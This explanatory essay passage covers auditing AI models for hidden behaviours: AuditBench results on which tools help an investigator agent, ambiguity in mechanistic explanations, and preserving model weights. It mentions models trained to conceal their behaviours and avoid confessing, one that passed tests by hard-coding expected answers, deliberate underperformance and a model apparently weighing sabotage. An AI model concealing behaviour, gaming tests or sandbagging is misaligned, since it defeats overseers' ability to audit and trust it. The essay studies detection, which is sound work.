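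The researchers trained 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession. They taught each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. To discourage confession, they trained some models to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the others with a method that also penalised confessions.

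The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and set that model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model and configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

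Three of the tools need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside the chat format. The agent could use each tool directly or through a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success |
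|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools used the model's internals: steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. How much the tools helped depended on the model's training.

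| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Ordinary chat | Average with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | – | 3.5 points below ordinary chat |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | – | 3.8 points below ordinary chat |

The last group was the hardest for every kind of tool. Nine of the 12 scored below ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. But text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles how those models learned the behaviour.

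These results don't show that internal tools are useless for explaining a model. The agent only had to name a behaviour, such as flattery, without explaining its mechanism, and ten guesses is generous. The models learned their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, so accidental misbehaviour in a frontier model might be harder to find. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest investigator available in December 2026.

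Earlier audits give mixed evidence on whether internal access helps. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the three teams that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In another study they cite, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much better than agents that relied on prompts. Internal access seems most useful when a developer can compare two versions of a model, which is a good reason to keep both.

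### Evidence that an investigator can't use

Several of the AuditBench tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent barely used a tool. For example, it never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill an answer, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

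In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these instead of looking elsewhere. Agents that read Petri's transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat, and found some behaviours more often but missed others that ordinary chat would have revealed.

The hardest step was often thinking of the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed tests by including the expected answers instead of solving the problem. One of its sparse autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check for answers copied from the tests. Someone who already suspected this could have confirmed it quickly.

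Clues that better suited the investigator made a large difference. On one version of a model that was sceptical about specific laws on AI, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the helper-model tools raised it to 15.

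The nurse's lawyer would face the same difficulty. A list of the 50 most active features at each token of her application might well include one for house prices, but it would appear among thousands of entries about punctuation, dates and job titles. Developers who disclose internal evidence to a regulator or court should therefore include the software for searching it, and reviewers will need people who know what to search for.

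### Several explanations for one network

Even a skilled investigator may find more than one explanation that fits. For example, a tiny network might refer an application to a loan officer when exactly one of two warning signs is present. It computes two internal values, subtracts twice the second from the first, and refers the application if the result is above 0.5.

| Warning signs | First value | Second value | Result | Refer? |
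|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One analyst might conclude that the network counts the signs and cancels the referral when the count reaches two. Another might conclude that the first value records whether any sign is present, the second records whether both are, and the network refers cases with any sign but not both. Both accounts give the right decision in every row, and both correctly predict what happens when the analysts copy an internal value from one row into another. For example, copying the second value from the top row into the bottom row gives a result of 2 and a referral. The analysts disagree about what the first value represents even though they know everything about this network.

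In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found such ambiguity throughout small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations. If large models have the same ambiguity, the bank's expert and the nurse's expert could present incompatible explanations that both pass the usual tests.

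Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to change it. This would satisfy a bank that wants to stop its model from penalising Northside, since the bank can use any explanation that leads to a working fix. It would help the lawyer less, because using house prices may have different legal consequences from using ethnicity.

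Researchers can also demand stricter tests. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if analysts may translate between the two in arbitrarily complicated ways. They perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a task those models couldn't do. Allowing only simple translations rules out such matches but requires an assumption about how networks store information.

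Some rival explanations are also compatible. The Clock and Pizza procedures, for example, differ in their details but may both be versions of one broader method. A large model handles many tasks with the same weights, so an explanation that fits one task by luck might fail on the next. But a large model also has many more parts from which to build a false explanation, so it's hard to know whether scale makes the problem better or worse.

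Internal evidence is still worth considering despite the objection. Suppressing grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 presented its work, and that result holds whichever account of the mechanism is right. But a developer that reports a mechanism should also report which alternatives it considered and which experiment ruled out each one. If it hasn't ruled out an alternative, someone else with access to the model may be able to do so later.

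### Keeping the model for later study

Interpretability tools change quickly. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the April card, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training transcripts with sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and distress. By June, Anthropic's investigator relied mainly on a natural language autoencoder, and sparse autoencoders had failed to measure grader awareness. The written findings in both cards are fixed at publication, but a later researcher with the model, the inputs and the tools could check whether the autoencoder's "weighing sabotage" description had any basis in the model's internal states.

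NIST's optional field for interpretability would hold a summary of such work, but a researcher needs the material itself, which means the exact version of the model's weights and the full transcripts, including hidden instructions and tool results. The researcher also needs the probe directions and the prompts that produced them, the weights of any autoencoder, the positions of the sampled tokens, and the judging model with its instructions. AuditBench comes close to this standard, since Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, their training data, the agent and the evaluation framework.

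In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is valuable but doesn't clearly cover training snapshots. The June study of grader awareness used a different version of Mythos 5, and the September examples came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic deleted those versions, nobody could repeat either analysis exactly.

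The risk of theft is a much better reason for deleting them than the cost of storage, which would be about $40 a month for one copy of a trillion-weight model at the price assumed earlier. In the June card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Every extra copy is another target, and versions trained without safeguards are the most dangerous to lose. A stolen model can't be recalled, and its biological capabilities will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today unless defences improve.

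A retired model is easier to protect than one in daily use, because customers don't need access to it. The developer can keep it encrypted and offline, divide the keys among several people, and have reviewers work on it in a secure facility. The developer can also publish a hash of the weights so that reviewers can check they have the right version. It could keep only the snapshots that support a published finding, and delete a version without safeguards once its tests no longer matter. These precautions make re-examining a model slower and more expensive, but deleting the model would make it impossible.

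The balance is easier for the bank to strike, because a loan scorer built on a small model would be of little use to someone developing a weapon. The main danger is to privacy, since the model may have memorised some people's finances from its training data. The bank should therefore apply the same access restrictions and deletion date to the weights as to the stored applications.
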